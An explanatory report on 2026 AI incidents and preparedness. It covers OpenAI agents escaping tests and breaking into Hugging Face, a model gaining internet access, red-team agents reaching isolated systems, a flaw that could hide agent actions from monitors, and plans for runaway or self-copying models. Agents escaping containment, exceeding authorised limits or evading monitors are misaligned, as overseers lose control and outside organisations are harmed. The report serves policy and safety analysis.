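OpenAI had better protection available than it was using. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later tests led it to believe the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Its monitoring also did not cover every model that was using tools. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated on the models its staff worked with and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it could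 have responded sooner to some early signals.

Much of OpenAI's response was new. It first stopped its advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

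OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Software checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. An increase that large gives a developer under pressure a reason to leave some runs unmonitored.

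### Astra reaches Critical, August to September 2026

OpenAI was still changing its systems when it found that its next model might be more dangerous than any before it. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

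On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security, paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model, and to tell outside testers how to run it securely.

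OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development but did not specify what they should be. OpenAI worked this out over the following weeks, and on 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. By then some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks remained paused. The largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August.

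OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, by which time the evidence had become much stronger. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and, while solving the problems, found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could take over a computer through a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

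This is better evidence than in either biology case, because the model performed the dangerous task itself instead of answering questions about it. The rating still depends on which targets count as well protected, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra failed against Irregular's fully protected targets.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The full halt that the framework requires for a Critical model without a standard never took effect, because the company had confirmed the rating and approved the safeguards by the same day. The partial pauses from 7 August onwards had some of the same effect. But if a developer can choose when to confirm a rating, it also controls when the strictest rule begins to apply.

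When OpenAI released Astra later in September, it gave the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring around the model had to catch the remaining 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for an attack and interrupt it, even when the work was unrelated to security.

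OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat what had happened in July. It took the hardest tasks from the test that the agents had escaped and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems, so that a model could try to break into those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging about that behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about future incidents because the test was built around a past one.

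### The second escape and the September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted under the new security requirements, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for respecting such limits, so good behaviour in one model had not carried over reliably to its successor.

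OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, during which it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used unknown software flaws and badly configured services to move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, restricted its networks further and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. It reported that its agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from the monitors, which does not rule out a model getting out.

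The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents that it uncovered in a review begun after the July incident.

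One flaw from the September exercise shows how a fix can exist without reaching the people who need it. The flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months. The programmers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

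On 30 November OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. It had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing for shared rules that would bind its rivals too. It did not quantify the disadvantage.

### Which assumptions held

| Assumption | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will notice a dangerous model before release | Held, by the companies' own accounts | They strengthened safeguards before releasing Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra |
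| Tests will show whether a model has crossed the threshold | Failed for biology, held for Astra | Both biology decisions rested on doubt; Astra found and used unknown flaws |
| Safeguards will be ready in time | Held, with delays for Astra | Both companies began early on biology; OpenAI had to pause work on Astra |
| The framework covers the ability that causes concern | Held at OpenAI, failed at Anthropic | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold |
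| A model under test stays inside its test environment | Failed | Agents reached Hugging Face in July |
| New containment measures will hold once work restarts | Failed | A research model reached the internet on 20 September |
| The developer will stop when its controls fall short | Held for periods of weeks | OpenAI paused in the summer and again in September |
| Outsiders can confirm that repairs work | Not yet shown | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's |
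| A repair reaches users soon after somebody writes it | Failed for Brotli | The correction waited months for a new version |

The failures in this table are more informative than the successes. One escape proves that containment can fail, but the next developer may not have safeguards ready even though they were in place for three launches. The cases are also not independent. OpenAI assessed Astra within weeks of an embarrassing break-in, which gave its staff good reason to be careful, and it might have moved faster otherwise.

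This section covers only two companies, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A developer that missed a dangerous capability, or found one and didn't disclose it, would have made no announcement to study. A long period without a biological attack would not prove that the 2025 safeguards worked, because the models may have been below the threshold or nobody may have attempted one.

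The companies' accounts mostly end when a model goes on sale or training restarts. They include how many forbidden requests Astra refused, but not how many of the flaws it can find remain unfixed in other people's software. Apart from Brotli, these cases therefore don't test the assumption about repair speed that made the hypothetical developer's plan fail.

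## What have governments and companies prepared for a serious AI accident?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was mainly an attack on one company, and OpenAI could carry out much of the response on its own systems. A serious accident would affect people and services that no AI developer controls. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The cause might be an AI system that has escaped its developer's control or a person misusing a model, and in the first hours it may be unclear which.

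### The companies' private exercises

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the article. The executives consider a cyberattack on banks and utilities the most likely scenario. It might begin when a swarm of AI agents breaks out of a company's internal tests, or when somebody finds an unexpected use for a model already available.

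Most of the planning that Axios describes is about politics. Executives expect a fight over blame, with public anger at the companies, their leaders and President Trump, who has been reluctant to regulate AI. A month before the congressional elections, they assumed that the Democrats would gain power and move fast to shut AI down. They also thought a shutdown would be difficult, because many members of Congress are old and know little about AI, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and open-weight models capable of causing harm are already in circulation. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe, so they are mainly educating members of Congress.

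The public benefits from having laws ready. A study of past crises by the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the Deadlock on AI Governance* (March 2026), found that governments in a crisis mostly activate existing measures instead of inventing new ones. But if AI companies supply the ideas for those laws, the businesses that may have caused the accident will have shaped the response. The article also contains no example of a company practising how to stop a runaway model or help a bank reopen.

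OpenAI confirmed only that its teams run exercises on a range of scenarios, and added that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists "incident readiness exercises" among the elements of Anthropic's policy, so both companies seem to run exercises of some kind. Outsiders do not know how often the exercises take place, who takes part or what went wrong in them.

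The rest of the article depends on unnamed sources. Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but the article does not give their number or reasons. Later retellings have introduced mistakes. Axios mentioned a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker from China used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* attributed the campaign to a group of rogue AI agents instead. A government that made the same mistake might prepare the wrong response, because police can arrest a hacker but not an AI agent.

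More is known about how the companies would handle the first minutes of an incident. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), though it worked out that figure after it knew what the agents had done. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but has focused more on testing whether the monitors can recognise sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. This kind of monitoring covers only the systems that a developer runs itself.

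### What a response plan has to settle

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows that a government can work out what it would need in an AI emergency without estimating how likely the emergency is. It uses the case of an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's network and onto computers rented from a cloud company. Officials can ask who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need, such as access to cloud companies or the right to order a shutdown. A plan also needs a rule for deciding when the emergency is over.

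Detecting a serious AI accident currently depends mostly on developers. They test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little outside checking, according to the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Models may behave differently when tested, and developers cannot monitor every copy of an open-weight model. Specialists also disagree about which warning signs matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals or manipulating its operators.

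A government without access to a developer's systems could still look for their effects. Chatham House suggests that outside organisations use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor how they behave, much as financial regulators watch markets before inspecting a particular firm, but accepts that this would give only a partial view. Such monitoring might miss the escaped copy in the cloud example entirely, because that copy need not have a public interface.

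*Working out who is responsible* may be harder than noticing the damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first faced a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through networks around the world. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents. For example, a threat to retaliate might deter a foreign government, but there is no reason to think it would affect AI agents with unknown goals. If officials wrongly retaliated against China, they could start a second crisis.

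The participants wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, but noted that most people with the skills to do so are employed by private companies. The owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence. A government therefore needs arrangements with both groups before an attack, including permission to share data and a list of people to call.

*Deciding to act* requires agreement about what counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The term "loss of control" appears in California's AI safety law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice, but policymakers still do not share a practical understanding of it, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Officials could lose the first hours arguing about whether one escaped copy of an AI system counts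 as an emergency.

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions the government defines beforehand. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the use of a system and ask other countries for help. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers to prevent abuse. Automatic activation would save time, but someone would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and specialists might disagree, as they did about Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

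*Stopping the system* may take more than an off switch. Chatham House recommends that developers build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its output meets a dangerous condition, and "kill switches", which shut it down or pause it. These might not work on the copy in the cloud example, because the developer no longer controls the computers it runs on. The cloud company would have to cut it off, and if the copy had spread abroad, foreign governments might have to order other companies to do the same. According to Axios, a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI has support from both American parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Somani and colleagues write that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices.

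*Telling the right people* is difficult because private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems fail. Chatham House wants developers to set up emergency channels to their national governments, and to include energy and telecommunications companies in the wider network. It also recommends private lines between governments, modelled on the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, though they can settle definitions and limits in advance.

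Governments can also draft agreements before they have the political support to sign them. The United States had a full draft for phasing down a group of refrigerant gases years before countries agreed to it in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, and the existing text made agreement faster. Chatham House suggests preparing AI agreements in separate parts, so governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. It also proposes teams of specialists from allied countries, based in their AI safety institutes, who could help diagnose an incident. The World Health Organization already assembles medical teams across borders this way.

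*Ending the response* takes a separate decision. Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response to a loss of control into containing the system and neutralising the threat. By that standard, disconnecting the rented computers would not end the emergency, because another working copy might remain elsewhere. Officials may never prove that none exists, and each day that a hospital or bank stays disconnected as a precaution also does harm. The plan should therefore specify who may accept the remaining risk and what evidence they need before reconnecting anything.

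Specialists have already worked on parts of such a plan. In October 2025, RAND published an outline for planning a response to a loss of control over AI. A month earlier, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined how ready the United Kingdom was for AI security incidents, including misuse and disruption to critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues criticise both for covering one class of threat in depth and omitting the rest. This matters because the officials in RAND's exercise did not know at first what kind of incident they faced, so they would not have known which plan to use.

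### What governments have in place

Most of the new legal duties require developers to report incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, may not apply to anyone yet. Mengesha and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

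In all three cases, the developer's clear task is to send the report. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the laws assume an agency can identify the cause, contain the system and repair the damage, but don't specify how it would do so. A report that a model had copied itself to a cloud company's servers would be of little use to an office that could neither trace the copy nor order the company to remove it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) tries to close this gap. Under the proposal, the law would require incident reports after a model's public release, and a government agency would use them to track threats to national security and counter them quickly.

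The British government ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and impact in a confidential assessment and a public risk register. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated chance below one in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the rules may have changed. If they still apply, officials could exclude an AI accident because they expect the model that could cause it to be three years away. The register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible sudden emergency, so it assigns no department to respond to an AI accident.

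Britain has a second process that fits the problem better, the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests what the whole government could do in a crisis, whatever the cause. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, had people deliberately look for weaknesses in the results. But the government has not said which body should work out what an AI emergency would require across departments. Until it does, the assessment can reveal gaps in general preparation, but it does not make anyone responsible for the gaps specific to AI.

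American preparations began in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours on a simulated AI security incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They practised sharing information between companies and the government. The organisers did not disclose the scenario, and the exercise does not oblige the participants to act in a real incident.

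In November 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, become the lead agency for AI risks and that Congress give it enough funding for the role. A later presidential order, Executive Order 14409, created a classified government assessment of frontier AI while keeping regulation voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The assessment could help officials recognise a dangerous model, but someone else would still need the authority and staff to contain it.

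The White House has preferred that AI companies promise to police themselves, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes. In September 2026, the companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). All three measures operate inside the companies, so they might prevent an accident, but they do not set out what a power company or government agency should do after one.

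China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the events it covers, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Officials would therefore not have to argue about whether an AI incident belongs in the existing emergency system. To stop an escaped model, they would still need technical preparations, which the listing does not provide.

### Whether general emergency powers are enough

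Governments arguably do not need a special plan. They already deal with power cuts, failing banks and epidemics, and an engineer restoring electricity does much the same work whether a storm or an AI system caused the failure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre played a central part in the response to the WannaCry ransomware attack. A Democratic aide told Axios that politicians in Washington could set aside their divisions in a real crisis, as they had in 2008 and during COVID. Existing institutions can also take on new problems. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

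A detailed plan may also prepare a country for the wrong disaster. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and the plans were of little use against COVID-19. A plan for an AI cyberattack might also be of little use if the first catastrophe involved a biological weapon. Besides relying on general powers, governments can prepare for a wider range of scenarios, as an official review recommended. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) likewise draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where specialists prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

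General powers are most useful for dealing with the effects of an accident. Stopping the cause may require skills and equipment that no emergency service has. A minister may have the legal authority to order a shutdown, but somebody must first find out which computers the model is running on, who owns them and whether it has left copies elsewhere. In a small pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, raters thought governments could improvise some of the response to biological and cyber incidents, but little of the response to a loss of control.

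Past crises offer some support for both positions. The networks that responded to the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID formed mostly during those crises, so governments can improvise. But they had to do so while the damage was spreading, and Chatham House expects full improvisation to take too long in an AI emergency. Participants in RAND's exercise also wanted a detailed plan beforehand, including ways to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down. Their wish for a plan is weak evidence on its own, since most people facing an extreme crisis would want one. The specific tasks they named are stronger evidence for planning ahead, because each depends on technical access that officials would struggle to arrange in a few hours.

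General emergency powers may be enough to deal with much of the damage from a human attacker who uses AI to disable a bank or a power grid, but they are much less likely to be enough against a model that is still copying itself. Some of the missing preparation would be cheap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check that it can reach the right people at AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators.

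## How long is it before others have the same capability, and what can be done in that time?

An institution preparing for an AI emergency needs to know the *diffusion lag*, which is the time between the first system reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. In 2026, most estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

### How a capability spreads

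A rival laboratory may build a model with the same ability without copying the leader's method. By the end of November 2026, cryptographers were studying two separate lines of attack on the same family of encryption problems. Anthropic had found one, and the other built on a mathematical result from OpenAI, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers.

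The leading company also spreads a capability when it lowers the price, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Sol. More customers can then afford many attempts, although the company's safeguards still limit what they can do. If a developer releases the weights of a similarly capable model, users can remove its safeguards.

There is no typical delay before a theft, and a thief might take the model's weights in the first week. The thief might also take only what the model has discovered. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that if AI companies find new ways to break encryption, those methods may be vulnerable to theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, but a method for breaking a cipher may fit into one short paper, which the limit would hardly delay.

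For planning, the lag ends when someone willing to misuse the capability first gets it. Another laboratory developing the capability does not end the lag if that laboratory is careful, but might if it is careless.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this score by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The change is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

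The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had that long before. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

All these figures measure past lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each leading open model to the first closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months is the age of the level that GLM-5.2 matched, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach 60.

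The delay before others can use a capability to cause harm may be shorter or longer than the delay before other models match it on a benchmark. It is shorter if someone steals the model or bypasses the safeguards on a closed one. It may also be shorter because an attacker needs only one ability, and an open model with a mediocre average score may be strong in that one.

The lag may also be longer, for several reasons. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a public benchmark, so its score may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work. The largest open models need expensive hardware. An attacker still has to choose a target and avoid being caught. By the time an open model can find a flaw, the software's makers may have fixed it.

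Comparisons between released models also understate the lag, because a developer may have evidence of a capability before it releases the model. About a month before it released Astra, OpenAI had evidence that the model might be at the Critical level. If an open model matched Astra four months after Astra's release, the lag from the first evidence would be about five months. The extra month helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability before release.

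### The lag as time to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before others have the same capability an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments cannot keep an AI capability scarce for long without very intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. But the first system to reach a new level is usually expensive, and few organisations can build one. Society therefore has warning of what will soon be common, and can use the interval to build defences.

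Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what those defences might be in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm to be expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. A limit on who may use a model would not count, because it changes how far the capability spreads. They divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A cyberattack on a hospital shows the difference:

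- *Avoid:* police investigate and prosecute people who break into hospitals, so fewer people try.
- *Defend:* the hospital installs repairs for its software, so an attempt fails.
- *Remedy:* staff restore patient records from a copy kept offline, so a successful attack costs hours instead of weeks.

Anthropic used its lead over other developers mainly for defence when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that these included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic also worked with Mozilla to find several flaws in Firefox, some severe, which have since been repaired. A hospital benefits from such repairs without access to the model, but only after it updates its browsers.

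The three kinds of measure also have different schedules. A hospital can test its backups this month without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, but it can't install a repair until someone has written it.

### A formula for the exposed period

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on three quantities, all measured in months. Defenders start work *A* months after the capability first exists and need *R* months to finish. The capability becomes widely available after *L* months, the diffusion lag. Defenders finish at A + R, so the exposed period is

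E = max(0, A + R − L).

The "max" makes E zero if defenders finish before the capability spreads. Suppose software makers learn of the capability one month after it is first achieved, then need six months to repair their programs and get users to install the repairs. If an open-weight model can do the same four months after the capability is first achieved, then E = 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 months.

While E is above zero, starting the work a month sooner, finishing it in a month less, or delaying the spread by a month each shortens E by the same amount. A can be negative, because defenders may start before the capability exists. In the software example, defenders would close the gap if they started two months before the model arrives instead of one month after.

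Exposed periods of the same length can leave different shares of systems unrepaired. If defenders have already started repairs and work at a steady rate, the share still unrepaired when the capability spreads is E divided by R. In the software example, that share is half, and it falls to zero over the next three months.

| Case | A | R | L | Exposed period | Share still open at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
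| Software repairs | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 months | 50% |
| Software repairs, started three months sooner | −2 | 6 | 4 | None | None |
| The developer that releases its model after three months | 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 months | 67% |
| Replacing encryption | 1 | 54 | 4 | 51 months | 94% |

The third row is the invented developer whose model finds 3,000 serious flaws a month while software makers can repair 1,000. After three months the model has found 9,000 flaws, which would take nine months to repair if it then found no more. The developer itself sets L by deciding when to release the model. If the model kept finding 3,000 flaws a month, the makers would never catch up, however long the developer delayed the release. R is a fixed number only when defenders repair flaws faster than the model finds new ones.

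Repairs can also help attackers. A published repair shows where the flaw was, and a capable model can use that information to write an attack on computers that don't yet have the repair. The lag before somebody can attack those computers through that flaw may shrink to days, so their exposure depends on how fast their owners install updates.

### Why encryption takes years to replace

Most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve the problems behind two widely used methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments and companies are therefore moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist attacks by these computers.

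The move to post-quantum cryptography is slow. An American memo of June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The deadline for the remaining systems is 2035. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set deadlines of 2028 for initial planning, 2031 for moving high-priority systems, and 2035 for completing the move.

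The 54 months in the table run from June 2026 to the first American deadline. If an AI company found a practical way to break a widely used method, and others could do the same four months later, systems that took 54 months to change would be exposed for more than four years. An emergency would speed up the work, but even if agencies finished in 18 months, their systems would be exposed for 14 months.

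Organisations can install new software fairly quickly in some places but more slowly in others. By December 2026, 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, used post-quantum encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites themselves, supported it. A few browser makers can update most of the world's browsers, but servers have many owners.

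Hardware is even harder to update. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that some of the checks a device makes on its own basic software are difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An agency that buys the wrong equipment this year may have to replace it.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a similar inequality for quantum computers. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while it is still sensitive. For example, suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 8, and the quantum computer arrives in 15. Then *x* + *y* − *z* =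 3, and records sent in the last three years before the replacement is finished will still need protection when the quantum computer can decrypt them.

Mosca includes the life of the secret because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing so. The formula for E leaves out the life of the secret because a repaired program is safe from the old attack. No later repair can protect a file that has already been copied, so for secrets the useful work has to come before the capability exists, which means A has to be well below zero.

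### Anthropic's lattice result

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack it had found with unreleased Claude models on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum cryptographic methods. Rumours in the preceding days had falsely suggested that an AI company could break the encryption that protects banks and messages.

These methods use *lattices*, grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for quantum computers. Designers can make encryption faster by building the grid from a repeating algebraic pattern. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use these "structured" lattices.

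Anthropic's algorithm uses the pattern and would run on a quantum computer. Its advantage over the best earlier attacks grows with *n*, the size of each patterned block. The running time of those earlier attacks grows exponentially with *n*, so doubling *n* roughly squares the number of steps, for instance from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². For a fixed number of blocks, the new attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If that multiple were 1, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Cryptographers had not expected the problem to become harder so slowly.

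Those small numbers show only the rate of growth. At the sizes used in the standards, the new attack needs vastly more computing than the older attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of quantum bits, which are parts of the machine, but CIRG's figure counts steps in the calculation. Both standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. The new attack's running time rises steeply with the number of blocks, so adding them still makes the standards stronger.

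The result weakens long-term confidence in one design. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the attack to widely used encryption. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. A third standard, FN-DSA, also depends on structured lattices. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) says that cryptographers should reassess the strength of all three standards.

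The attack does not affect RSA or signatures built from hash functions. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the pattern. Its other papers strengthened the case for lattices without the pattern, which are less efficient but safer against this kind of attack.

CIRG and the British agency advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Stopping would leave them with RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Ryan advises organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed mistake is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is.

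By the formula, defenders were early. No practical attack exists, and this one would also need a machine nobody knows how to build. Defenders can use the warning to reduce R. CIRG recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one failure does not expose everything, and designing systems so that owners can quickly swap methods. Cryptographers were already used to planning this way, and *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes their field as one that actively prepares for its own methods to fail.

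The disclosure went less smoothly than the technical response. Anthropic gave several cryptographers its results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. By 26 November, *Nature* had published speculation about a devastating breakthrough. The leak did little damage because the attack was impractical. If it had been practical, rivals could have learned where to look from the rumour alone, and owners of vulnerable systems could have repaired very little in ten days.

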